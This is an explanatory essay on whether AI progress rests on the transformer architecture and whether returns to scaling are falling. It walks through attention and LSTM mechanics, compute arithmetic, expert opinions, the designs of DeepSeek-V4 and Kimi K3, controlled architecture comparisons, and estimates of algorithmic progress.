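# Does AI progress rest on the transformer, and are the returns to scaling falling?

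## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

In artificial intelligence, scaling means building systems with more and more computation and data. Companies have mostly scaled the transformer, a type of neural network that a team largely at Google published in 2017. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on its descendants. Many researchers and commentators say that recent progress in AI comes from enlarging this one design, and that enlarging it now brings smaller and smaller improvements. Forecasters who accept both claims will expect progress to slow, but those who accept only one may not.

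A prominent recent version of the claim comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which recruits a panel of researchers every five years to assess the field. The third panel, twelve people led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Smith's article *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026) reproduces the report's twelve main findings in full. In the first, the panel credits scaling with "the chief advances in generative AI over the last five years", but adds that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the most advanced work towards models that reason at length before they answer.

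Press coverage stated this more strongly. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives the panel's reasons as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing for the largest models. These are reasons to expect a change of method, and the panel expects a shift towards smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It does not forecast that progress will stop. In its last finding, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and writes that, "if the current pace is sustained", the next five should surprise people just as much. The panel leaves open whether progress will continue or flatten, and warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

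Another reason not to read the report as a verdict against the transformer is that Wooldridge, who presented the findings at Stanford on 18 November, set out to explain why insiders had too little faith in scaling. Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI100* (2026), described the talk as a look back at the previous panel's 2021 predictions and at why the field's own insiders "underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go".

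### From the LSTM to the transformer

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Before the transformer, the leading language models used long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

An LSTM reads a text one step at a time and carries a list of numbers along as its memory. In the form that became standard, the update at each word is

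c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

where c_t is the memory after word t, g_t is new content computed from that word and the network's previous output, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The gates f_t and i_t hold numbers between 0 and 1. They set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. With f_t near 1 and i_t near 0 the memory passes through almost unchanged, so something from the start of a long sentence can survive to its end.

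Each memory depends on the previous one, c_(t−1), so an LSTM can't compute the memory after word 1,000 until it has computed the memory after word 999. Researchers train neural networks on graphics chips, which are badly suited to such sequential work. Engineers designed these chips to colour millions of pixels at once, so they have thousands of small arithmetic units and work best when all of them are busy. Feeding an LSTM many texts in parallel uses some of the idle units, but the chip's own memory limits how many texts it can process at once.

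Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the chain. In a transformer each position in the text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at position i with the key at position j by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It does this for every j, and then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

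weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the key, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output at position i is the average of all the values, using these weights. This operation is called attention. In "she dropped the glass on the tiles and it broke", a trained model can give "glass" a large weight when it processes "it". A transformer stacks many layers of attention, with ordinary neural-network layers in between.

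Within a layer, no position has to wait for the result at another, so the chip can process a whole text in a few very large matrix multiplications, the work it does best. During training, the full text is already available, so the model practises predicting the second word from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all in one pass. A mask hides the later words from each position so that the model can't copy the answer. When generating text, however, the model has to produce each word before it can build on it, so a transformer works step by step, much as an LSTM does.

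The computation attention needs grows with the square of a text's length. A text of 1,000 words has a million pairs of positions, and one of 10,000 words has a hundred million. An LSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length. This is why some newer models replace part of the attention with layers that need less computation, some of them close relatives of the recurrent networks that the transformer displaced.

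In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues compared their transformer models with Google's LSTM-based system on English-to-German translation, using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The LSTM system scored 24.6 after roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations of training. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh of that computation, and the larger one scored 28.4 with about the same computation as the LSTM. People who hope for "the next transformer" want a similar advance, in which a new design performs better with the same computation and runs at full speed on existing chips.

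Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. The transformer appears to be such a case. If so, the case that no better architecture exists is weaker than the transformer's dominance suggests, and a rival would have to outperform it on chips that manufacturers now design with transformers in mind.

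### Where the computation goes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a transformer there is a handy approximation: six operations for each parameter and each word of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Two of the six operations go into making a prediction, and about four into working out how to change the parameters after an error. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion words therefore needs about

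6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most of this has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss is the model's average error in those predictions. Before 2024, people who spoke of scaling generally meant pretraining, and the scaling laws they cited were fitted formulas that predict the loss from a model's size, data or compute.

Reasoning training comes afterwards and is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a program that must pass a set of tests. A checker marks the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way learn to work through a problem at length, going back when an approach fails. OpenAI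 brought the method to wide attention in September 2024 with a model called o1.

Longer working takes more inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Generating one word takes about two operations per parameter, not counting the extra computation for attention over long texts. For the model above, an answer of 1,000 words takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 100,000 words of working, the answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much. A company with many customers can generate 300 million such answers, which together use as much computation as all of the model's pretraining.

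This arithmetic bears on the AI100 statement. idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat, in der Breite angekommen* (2026), a German release from the University of Bonn, where one of the panel's authors works, attributes the move towards reasoning models and extra inference compute to limits on data and computing. But a reasoning model can still be a transformer, and extra inference compute adds to total compute. People can therefore conclude that scaling is ending if they take the word to mean pretraining, or that it is continuing at inference if they take it to mean total computation. Much of the public disagreement is about what "scaling" means.

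### Four claims in one

The popular argument contains four claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

1. Frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones of their day, share one architecture.
2. Their gains come mainly from compute.
3. The returns to scale are falling.
4. Progress will therefore slow unless a new architecture arrives.

A shared architecture implies little about where the gains came from. Jet airliners have kept much the same shape since the late 1950s, a tube with swept wings and engines slung beneath, but their engines, materials and wing sections have changed, and the fuel they burn per passenger has fallen by more than half. Similarly, two AI models might both count as transformers but differ in their data, training methods and most of their internal parts. Someone who knew only that both were transformers would give too much of the credit to size.

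The claim about compute is also hard to judge. The AI100 panel speaks of "ever more compute and ever more data", and over the past decade laboratories have increased both at once while also improving their methods. To work out how much of the gain came from compute, researchers must estimate what the same compute would have achieved with the older methods. That takes experiments or careful statistics, because a chart of growing model sizes doesn't separate the effects.

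Whether returns are falling depends on the unit. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, the return per tenfold increase is constant, but the return per operation falls steeply because each increase takes ten times as many operations as the one before. "Falling returns" can also refer to money. Constantin reports the panel's finding that AI's economic effect does not yet show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and quotes its line that "AI is not yet paying its way". This finding concerns revenue and productivity, and it could hold even if the models' improvement had not slowed.

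A limit on supply is a different matter. If good text runs out, laboratories cannot buy more of it at the old price, but the next trillion words, if they existed, might help as much as predicted. The panel's first finding concerns supply limits, but people often cite it as though it showed that each unit of scale now achieves less than it should.

The fourth claim matters most to a forecaster and has the least support of its own. Its "therefore" depends on two premises that usually go unstated: that spending on compute cannot grow fast enough to offset any fall in returns, and that only a new architecture can make up the difference. Better data, better training methods or longer reasoning might also make up the difference. The AI100 panel names several ways forward, none of which requires replacing the transformer. The claim also leaves out the delay between an architecture's publication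 and its effects. The transformer appeared in June 2017, and ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022. If a successor took as long, one published tomorrow would still have little effect on a forecast of the next two years.

### Who holds which part

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), made the case for falling returns early. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay of March 2022, he called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and suggested that the field might already be near the point of diminishing returns. The forecast at the end covers how this and other predictions of a wall turned out. Marcus wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and facts. In July 2025 he argued that reasoning models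 such as OpenAI's o3 owed part of their success to running ordinary computer code as they worked, which he counted as a symbolic method and a vindication of his view. So he accepts that returns are falling but disputes that compute produced most of the recent gains. If he is right about compute, progress can continue after the gains from scaling fade, provided that laboratories keep adding such tools.

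Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different complaint. In February 2023 he wrote that on the highway to human-level AI a large language model "is an off-ramp". This is a judgement about whether language models lead to human-level AI, not about how fast they will improve, so it gives little help to a forecaster who wants to know how well AI systems will write software in two years. LeCun rejects what language models learn to predict, but his proposed alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), can still use transformers. A JEPA learns by predicting an abstract summary of a missing part of an image or video, whereas a language model predicts the next word. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, Duval, Misra and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun co-wrote, describes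 a version for images whose networks were vision transformers.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, appears to expect that scaled-up transformers will keep improving but still fall short of what he wants from them. People often quote him, though, as a convert to the view that scaling is over. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 he said that pretraining as the field knows it "will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to learn from. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Commentators took this as a forecast of stagnation. Within days he replied in a public post that scaling the current approach would "keep leading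 to improvements" and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. That reply is hard to reconcile with a claim that progress is about to slow. In the interview he had identified the gap as generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, at which he thinks models are far worse than people.

Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere before co-founding her own company, goes further than Sutskever. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relation between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing fast. Her best evidence is a series of small models that outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine performance, but weaker evidence that size has stopped helping, since the methods that improved the small models might improve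 a large one too. Hooker also sat on the AI100 panel, as Constantin notes, so a forecaster who treats her essay and the panel's first finding as independent evidence is partly double-counting.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the clearest example of someone who accepts parts of the claim without accepting all of it. In November 2024 he answered reports of a slowdown with the words "there is no wall". In *Three Observations* (2025) he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This means returns diminish, because each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources again. Altman grants that returns per dollar fall but denies that this implies a slowdown. He presented the formula as good news because he thinks the gains will continue for anyone who can pay for them. In 2026 he also bet that researchers would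 find another architecture as large a step forward as the transformer had been, which he expects to add to scaling. He runs a company that raises money on this view, which is a reason to give his optimism about spending less weight than his formula.

Another Stanford publication, the AI Index, counters the talk of limits. It is a yearly collection of measurements that grew out of AI100, and its ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out in April. According to the news site Claw Times, its co-chair Yolanda Gil told MIT Technology Review that the technology "continues to improve, and it's just not plateauing in any way". The chapter on performance, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), reports that a Google system, Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, after a silver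 with 28 points the year before. But the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Claw Times gives 8.9% on the same test for Claude Opus 4.6, which was among the best models on a set of very hard expert questions.

April's "not plateauing" and November's "constraints" can both be correct, because the Index measures what the systems can do and the AI100 finding concerns what goes into them. The Index is evidence that progress had not stopped by the end of 2025. It is poor evidence about returns, since the scores would look the same whether the gains took ten times as much computation each year or no extra computation. The Index also needs some care as a record of capability, because Stanford HAI's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), says that capabilities are "advancing quickly" and that the ability to measure them is advancing less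 quickly.

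## Check how much of the 2017 design is still in use

The claim that frontier AI systems share one architecture is easy to check where companies publish their designs. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do, and their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models whose largest, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot, which signs its publications as Kimi, announced K3 in July (Kimi, 2026), and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), came out later that month. K3's attention layers come from a smaller research model, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Kimi Linear*.

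OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their best models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 called it a transformer but withheld its size and further details of the architecture. Kimi ranks K3, whose design is published, behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the published designs belong to models somewhat short of the best. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found only transformers among the top ten models on every major benchmark. For closed models, such a count depends on what their makers disclose.

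### Component by component

| Component | Transformer of 2017 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Each position compares itself with all the others | Each position compares itself with compressed blocks of earlier text, and with the latest words in full | Three layers with a recurrent memory for every layer of full attention |
| Position encoding | Sine waves added to the input | Rotation of part of each query and key | In *Kimi Linear*, none in the full-attention layers; the recurrent layers track word order |
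| Normalisation | LayerNorm after each layer | RMSNorm, including on queries and keys | In *Kimi Linear*, RMSNorm on the output of each attention head |
| Feed-forward layers | Two matrices with a simple cut-off at zero (ReLU) | Three matrices, one acting as a gate (SwiGLU) | A new activation function, the Sigmoid Tanh Unit |
| Mixture of experts | None | 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters active per token | 16 of 896 experts; 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters active per token |
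| Links between layers | Each layer adds its output to one running sum | Several running sums, with learned mixing between them | Each layer chooses which earlier layers to draw on |

The largest changes are in attention, mainly to save memory. To produce a new word, a transformer needs the keys and values of all the earlier words, so it stores them in a KV cache. Dubach estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs a cache of roughly 320 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens, more than most single chips can hold. Reasoning models make the problem worse because they generate so much text before they answer.

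DeepSeek merges the cache entries of every m tokens into a single weighted average. It alternates two types of layer, both of which also keep the most recent words uncompressed. In one, a small scoring network picks the k merged entries most relevant to the current word, and attention runs only over those. The other merges entries much more heavily and runs attention over all the merged entries. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. Compression divides the quadratic part of the computation by a large constant, but that part still grows with the square of the text's length. If a layer merged every 100 tokens, a million tokens would leave 10,000 entries, and doubling the text would double both the number of entries and the number of words for which the layer must process them.

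Position encoding is necessary because attention ignores order. If someone shuffled the earlier words, the weighted average would come out the same. The 2017 team added a pattern of sine waves to the numbers representing each word. Most current models use rotary encoding, which turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. With R_i as the rotation for position i,

(R_i q) · (R_j k) = q · (R_(j−i) k)

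so the score depends on how far apart two words are, whatever their absolute positions. V4-Pro rotates only the last 64 numbers of each list. Kimi Linear has no position encoding in its full-attention layers and relies on its recurrent layers, where older entries fade. On a set of tests with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, this version averaged 54.5, compared with 51.8 for an otherwise identical model with rotary encoding, according to *Kimi Linear*.

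Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a deep network from growing or shrinking out of control. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each one, then divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which takes less computation. DeepSeek also applies RMSNorm just before attention, to stop the attention scores from exploding during training.

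A mixture of experts splits each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold most of a large model's parameters. Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-operations rule, leaving out attention. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters on every token would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶. A company can therefore build a much larger model with the same training compute, although a model that uses 3% of its parameters at a time won't perform as well as one of equal size that uses them all.

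The links between layers stayed the same for longer. In 2017 each layer added its output to a running sum that passed through the whole network. DeepSeek runs several such sums in parallel and mixes them with a matrix whose entries are never negative and whose rows and columns each add up to one, so the mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers the network has. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became unstable without this constraint. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that each layer in K3 can select the earlier layers it draws on, whereas the older design summed them all equally.

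V4-Pro is still recognisably based on the 2017 design. It alternates softmax attention with feed-forward layers and trains on all positions at once, and DeepSeek says it retains the transformer architecture. K3 is harder to classify because three quarters of its attention layers have a recurrent memory.

### How a hybrid works

Hybrid architectures such as K3 mix full attention with layers whose memory has a fixed size. (DeepSeek also calls its attention "hybrid", but it mixes two forms of attention and has no recurrent layers.) The fixed size comes from removing the softmax. Without it, the output at word t is the sum over earlier words j of (q_t · k_j) v_j. The query q_t appears in every term, so the layer can take it outside the sum:

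output_t = S_t q_t, where S_t = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ

S_t is a table of numbers that stays the same size as each new word updates it. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut because it puts the query and the key together inside an exponential, so the layer can't add up the contributions of earlier words before it has the query.

In each attention head of Kimi Linear, every key and every value has 128 numbers. The table therefore has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. Ordinary attention with the same dimensions stores 256 numbers per word, so it exceeds that total after 64 words.

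A table that only accumulates will fill up with stale and overlapping entries. The recurrent layer in K3, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), deals with this in two steps:

S′ = S_(t−1) Diag(α_t)

S_t = S′ + β_t (v_t − S′ k_t) k_tᵀ

In the first step, the layer multiplies each column of the table by its own α, a number between 0 and 1 that acts as the LSTM's forget gate does. In the second step, the layer looks up what the table currently returns for the new key and adds only the correction needed to make it return the new value, scaled by a number β.

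KDA trains faster than an LSTM because its gates depend only on the layer's input at each word, while an LSTM's gates also depend on the network's previous output. The chip can therefore compute all of KDA's gates at once, then process the text in chunks, using large matrix multiplications within each chunk and passing the table from one chunk to the next.

But a fixed table can't remember everything exactly. If a model has to repeat a string of random tokens backwards, full attention can look up each token, while the task gets harder for recurrent layers as the string grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept some full attention and tried several proportions with the same training compute. They measured perplexity, which shows how hard the next token is to predict (a perplexity of 5 is like guessing among five equally likely options). *Kimi Linear* gives 5.77 for full attention alone, 5.66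 for one KDA layer per full attention layer, 5.65 for three, 5.70 for seven and 5.82 for fifteen. The gap between one and three is too small to mean much, so the reason to choose three is speed. With fifteen, the hybrid had so little full attention left that it did worse than the pure transformer.

Dubach mentions a theorem that attention must take quadratic time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, and another that there are tasks on which every substitute using less compute falls short. Together, these support hybrids, which Dubach also expects, better than they support his conclusion that the transformer "has a ceiling, and the ceiling is proved". A minimum running time for attention doesn't limit what a model with attention can do, and the second theorem shows an advantage of attention.

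### Rivals in controlled tests

The fairest way to compare architectures is to train both on the same data at several model sizes and see which predicts better (has a lower loss) for a given amount of training compute. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer this way with xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM that trains in parallel. Its 672 training runs, 292 with transformers and 380 with xLSTMs, used models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP of compute. Throughout this range, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute.

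They suggest that this is because an xLSTM takes less compute to train than a transformer of equal size, so the same compute budget can train a larger one. When each type of model is the best size for its budget, loss depends on size in much the same way for both. The xLSTM's advantage grows with longer texts. As Beck and colleagues lengthened the training texts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget got smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

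There are several reasons for caution. Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the paper, and some of the team work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The team adapted its training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model. Their transformer follows Llama 2, a Meta design from 2023 with full attention in every layer and no experts. A transformer with DeepSeek's compressed attention would use much less compute on the operation that xLSTM saves on. The loss is an average over all words, so it can hide failures at exact recall. The largest run used about a hundredth of V4-Pro's training compute.

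The Kimi Linear team also tested its own design, but its test was harder in one respect. Its transformer already had a mixture of experts and a compressed cache, and the team tuned the training settings for that transformer, then used them for the hybrid without retuning. At five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, the hybrid used training compute more efficiently. The team then trained both designs with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP each. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the hybrid scored 51.0% and the transformer 47.2%. On a set of long-text tests, the hybrid averaged 54.5 and the transformer 52.2.

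Zhang and colleagues claim in the abstract of *Kimi Linear* that the hybrid wins on all the tasks by "a sizeable margin", but in the full results the two designs tied on the MATH benchmark at 54.7, and the transformer did better on two of the long-text tests, LongBench v2 (36.1 against 35.0) and Frames (60.5 against 58.8). Another hybrid in the same experiment, with a coarser forgetting rule, scored 51.2 on long texts, below the transformer. So recurrent layers don't guarantee an improvement, and the design of the memory matters. The hybrid read text no faster than the transformer up to 16,000 tokens, but 2.9 times as fast at a million. It also needed up to 75% less cache, as expected when only one layer in four keeps a cache that grows with the text.

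Kimi K3 has about 35 times as many active parameters as that test model. It keeps the ratio of three KDA layers to one of full attention, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives K3's score on Artificial Analysis's independent index as 57.1, fourth among 580 models at the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9. This is good evidence that a model with mostly recurrent memory layers can come close to the frontier, but it doesn't show how much those layers helped. Kimi claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure also includes the effects of new links between layers, sparser experts, and better data and training.

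### Programmes that change more than the architecture

xLSTM and the hybrids replace a single part of the network, the layer that moves information between words. Other researchers think the problem is elsewhere, in what the models learn from or what they learn to predict. The AI news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes several of these programmes. It also observes of scaling that there is "little hard evidence to suggest that it'll stop working any time soon".

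Advocates of world models, including LeCun, think language models lack a picture of cause and effect good enough to plan with. A world model learns from video and other sensory data how actions change a scene, so a machine can simulate a move before making it. In the best result the site describes, a robot running on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. That is real generalisation, but so far such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this planning to abstract goals such as launching a product.

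Researchers in a related programme want systems to learn from their own experience by reinforcement learning, with little or no human-prepared material. They object that a language model studies the record of what humans have learned and then stops learning, because its parameters stay fixed. The method's clearest successes are in games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go to a superhuman level by playing against itself. Games can easily be repeated millions of times and always end with a clear result, unlike most useful work. The programme also has not yet shown that machines can learn from as little experience as people do. An article in Transformer notes that Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, whereas the article's writer got a licence after 50 hours of supervised practice. Reasoning training has brought part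 of this programme into language models.

Neurosymbolic researchers want the mixture of neural networks and symbolic methods that Marcus favours, because a network can't guarantee that a rule holds in every case. AlphaGeometry, a system of this kind that Google DeepMind published in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. A language model proposed extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program worked out what followed from them. Geometry suits this method because its rules are few and exact, but it is less clear what the symbolic program would contain for a task such as writing a market report.

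These programmes rely on the transformer more than their advocates' rhetoric suggests. AlphaGeometry's language model was a transformer, and V-JEPA 2 and the earlier JEPA for images are made of vision transformers. Diffusion language models, which start from a masked or noisy text and refine many words at once, also use transformers. They include LLaDA, which Dubach reports matches the similarly sized Llama 3 8B. A breakthrough in any of these programmes could therefore leave the transformer in place, and a recurrent network could replace it without meeting any of LeCun's or Marcus's objections.

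### Better design, or better fit to the chips

Every model in the table still uses attention, so attention's merits must explain part of the transformer's nine-year dominance. Moonshot had strong financial reasons to remove full attention from K3 altogether, because it is the expensive part at long context lengths, but kept it in a quarter of the layers. The transformer has also spread well beyond text. *Why are we living the age of AI applications right now?* (2025), a history of the field, lists computer vision, protein folding and reinforcement learning among the areas it has influenced. This spread is weaker evidence of merit, since people also choose a tool because good software for it already exists.

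The other explanation is that chips, software and research effort are now geared to the transformer, as Hooker's hardware lottery would predict. Hardware has influenced researchers' judgment of a method before. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that before 2012 most machine-learning researchers regarded deep neural networks as computationally impractical, a problem that graphics chips later solved.

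Moonshot had to do extra engineering to leave the standard design. Its team devised an algorithm to make KDA run fast on existing chips. It also wrote new code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, because KDA doesn't fit the usual way of reusing computation from earlier requests. Hardware influences choices within the transformer too. DeepSeek suggests replacing the gated activation in its feed-forward layers with a simpler one, because exponentials and divisions slow the chip down.

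In the Kimi Linear tests, models with some attention beat those with only attention, and those with very little did worst. These results suggest that attention isn't simply better than its rivals, but also that chips and habit don't fully explain its use. If they did, a purely recurrent model with equally good software should do as well as a hybrid. Attention seems to be useful for exact recall, while its use in every layer is probably due in large part to chips and habit.

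In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how unevenly research effort is spread across topics, using 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Over the same years, AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

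They also labelled each researcher by the main subfield of that person's papers in each year (AI, systems or theory) and counted 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.81% ended in AI. This implies a net movement into AI, whatever the field's size. Every departure from AI is among the 46.19% of changes that ended elsewhere, so arrivals outnumbered departures by at least 70,000. Some of these changes may not be changes of career, since someone who publishes one paper a year, on computer vision one year and on networks the next, also counts as having moved.

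The study's boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the ideas the next one needs. To test this, Lu and colleagues counted a noun in the abstracts as a living idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that threshold. The number of living ideas rose after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017. It fell from its peak both times, more steeply after the transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. They say the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about large language models.

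Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, objects that new nouns are an imperfect measure of new ideas, since researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. It adds that the study can't show that the transformer caused the narrowing, because computing power and investment grew over the same period. It also says the study misses unpublished work in companies. The study's definition may also distort the end of the curve, because a noun new in 2025 would need a count for 2026 to qualify. The last year could dip for that reason alone unless the team corrected for it.

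The label "AI" covers papers on xLSTM as well as papers on transformers, so a move into AI isn't necessarily a move towards the transformer. The study supports the view that computer science has become more concentrated, which fits the explanation based on research effort. But it doesn't measure how well any model performs, so it can't show that a better architecture exists or that returns to scale are falling.

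### When a modified transformer stops being one

Whether AI progress rests on the transformer depends on how broadly the word is defined. If a transformer must have the components of the 2017 design, neither V4-Pro nor K3 is one, and the field has already moved on without settling on a single successor. Here the word means a network in which positions draw on one another through attention, so V4-Pro qualifies, and K3 qualifies in a quarter of its attention layers. A still broader definition would cover any network that alternates a layer for moving information between words with a feed-forward layer and trains on whole texts in parallel, but that would also include xLSTM and, most likely, whatever architecture comes next.

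A judge can defend any of these meanings but has to keep the same one throughout the argument. People who say that all recent progress rests on the transformer usually need a loose meaning that includes nine years of changes. When they add that progress will slow without a new architecture, they need a strict meaning that excludes such changes. But large improvements can arrive without a replacement if the meaning is loose, and new architectures have been arriving piece by piece for years if it is strict. A forecaster settling a bet on this should write down the criterion beforehand. "Most of its attention layers are recurrent" would already be true of K3, whereas "it contains no softmax attention" is true of neither model in the table.

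## Divide past gains among compute, architecture, other algorithms and data

To judge whether AI's gains came mainly from compute, researchers convert each better method into the extra compute that would have had the same effect. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new one needs.

Suppose a company's old training recipe takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and its new one takes 10²¹. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. If the company also uses ten times as much compute as before, its effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows thirtyfold. On a logarithmic scale, the new recipe accounts for log 3 / log 30, or about 32%, of that growth, and the extra compute accounts for the rest.

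Past gains can be divided neatly among compute, architecture, other algorithms and data only if each change yields the same gain at every scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers, the most important change of the period, probably doesn't.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected published results for some 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on text from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then fitted a formula in which a model's loss falls as its size N and its training text D grow, and in which both count for more with each passing year Y:

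loss = A / (N e^(aY))^α + B / (D e^(bY))^β

The constants a and b measure progress in methods. With a = 0.7, for example, a model would perform as well as one twice its size from the year before. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and got a gain of about 22,000 times, but they called the extrapolation naive and noted that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times. The result is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400 times, and one of 7.5 months gives about 22,000. The ends of the interval for the halving time give roughly 190 and 17 million.

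Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so compute accounts for a little under two thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. The paper also divides up the improvement in prediction using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have arrived. Compute's share was 60% to 95%, depending on which two models were compared. Better methods accounted for 41% of the improvement between a simple recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, and 7% between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

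Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer provided a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of all the progress in methods, or nearly two years' worth. They did not account for the length of the test passages, and transformers tend to do better with long ones.

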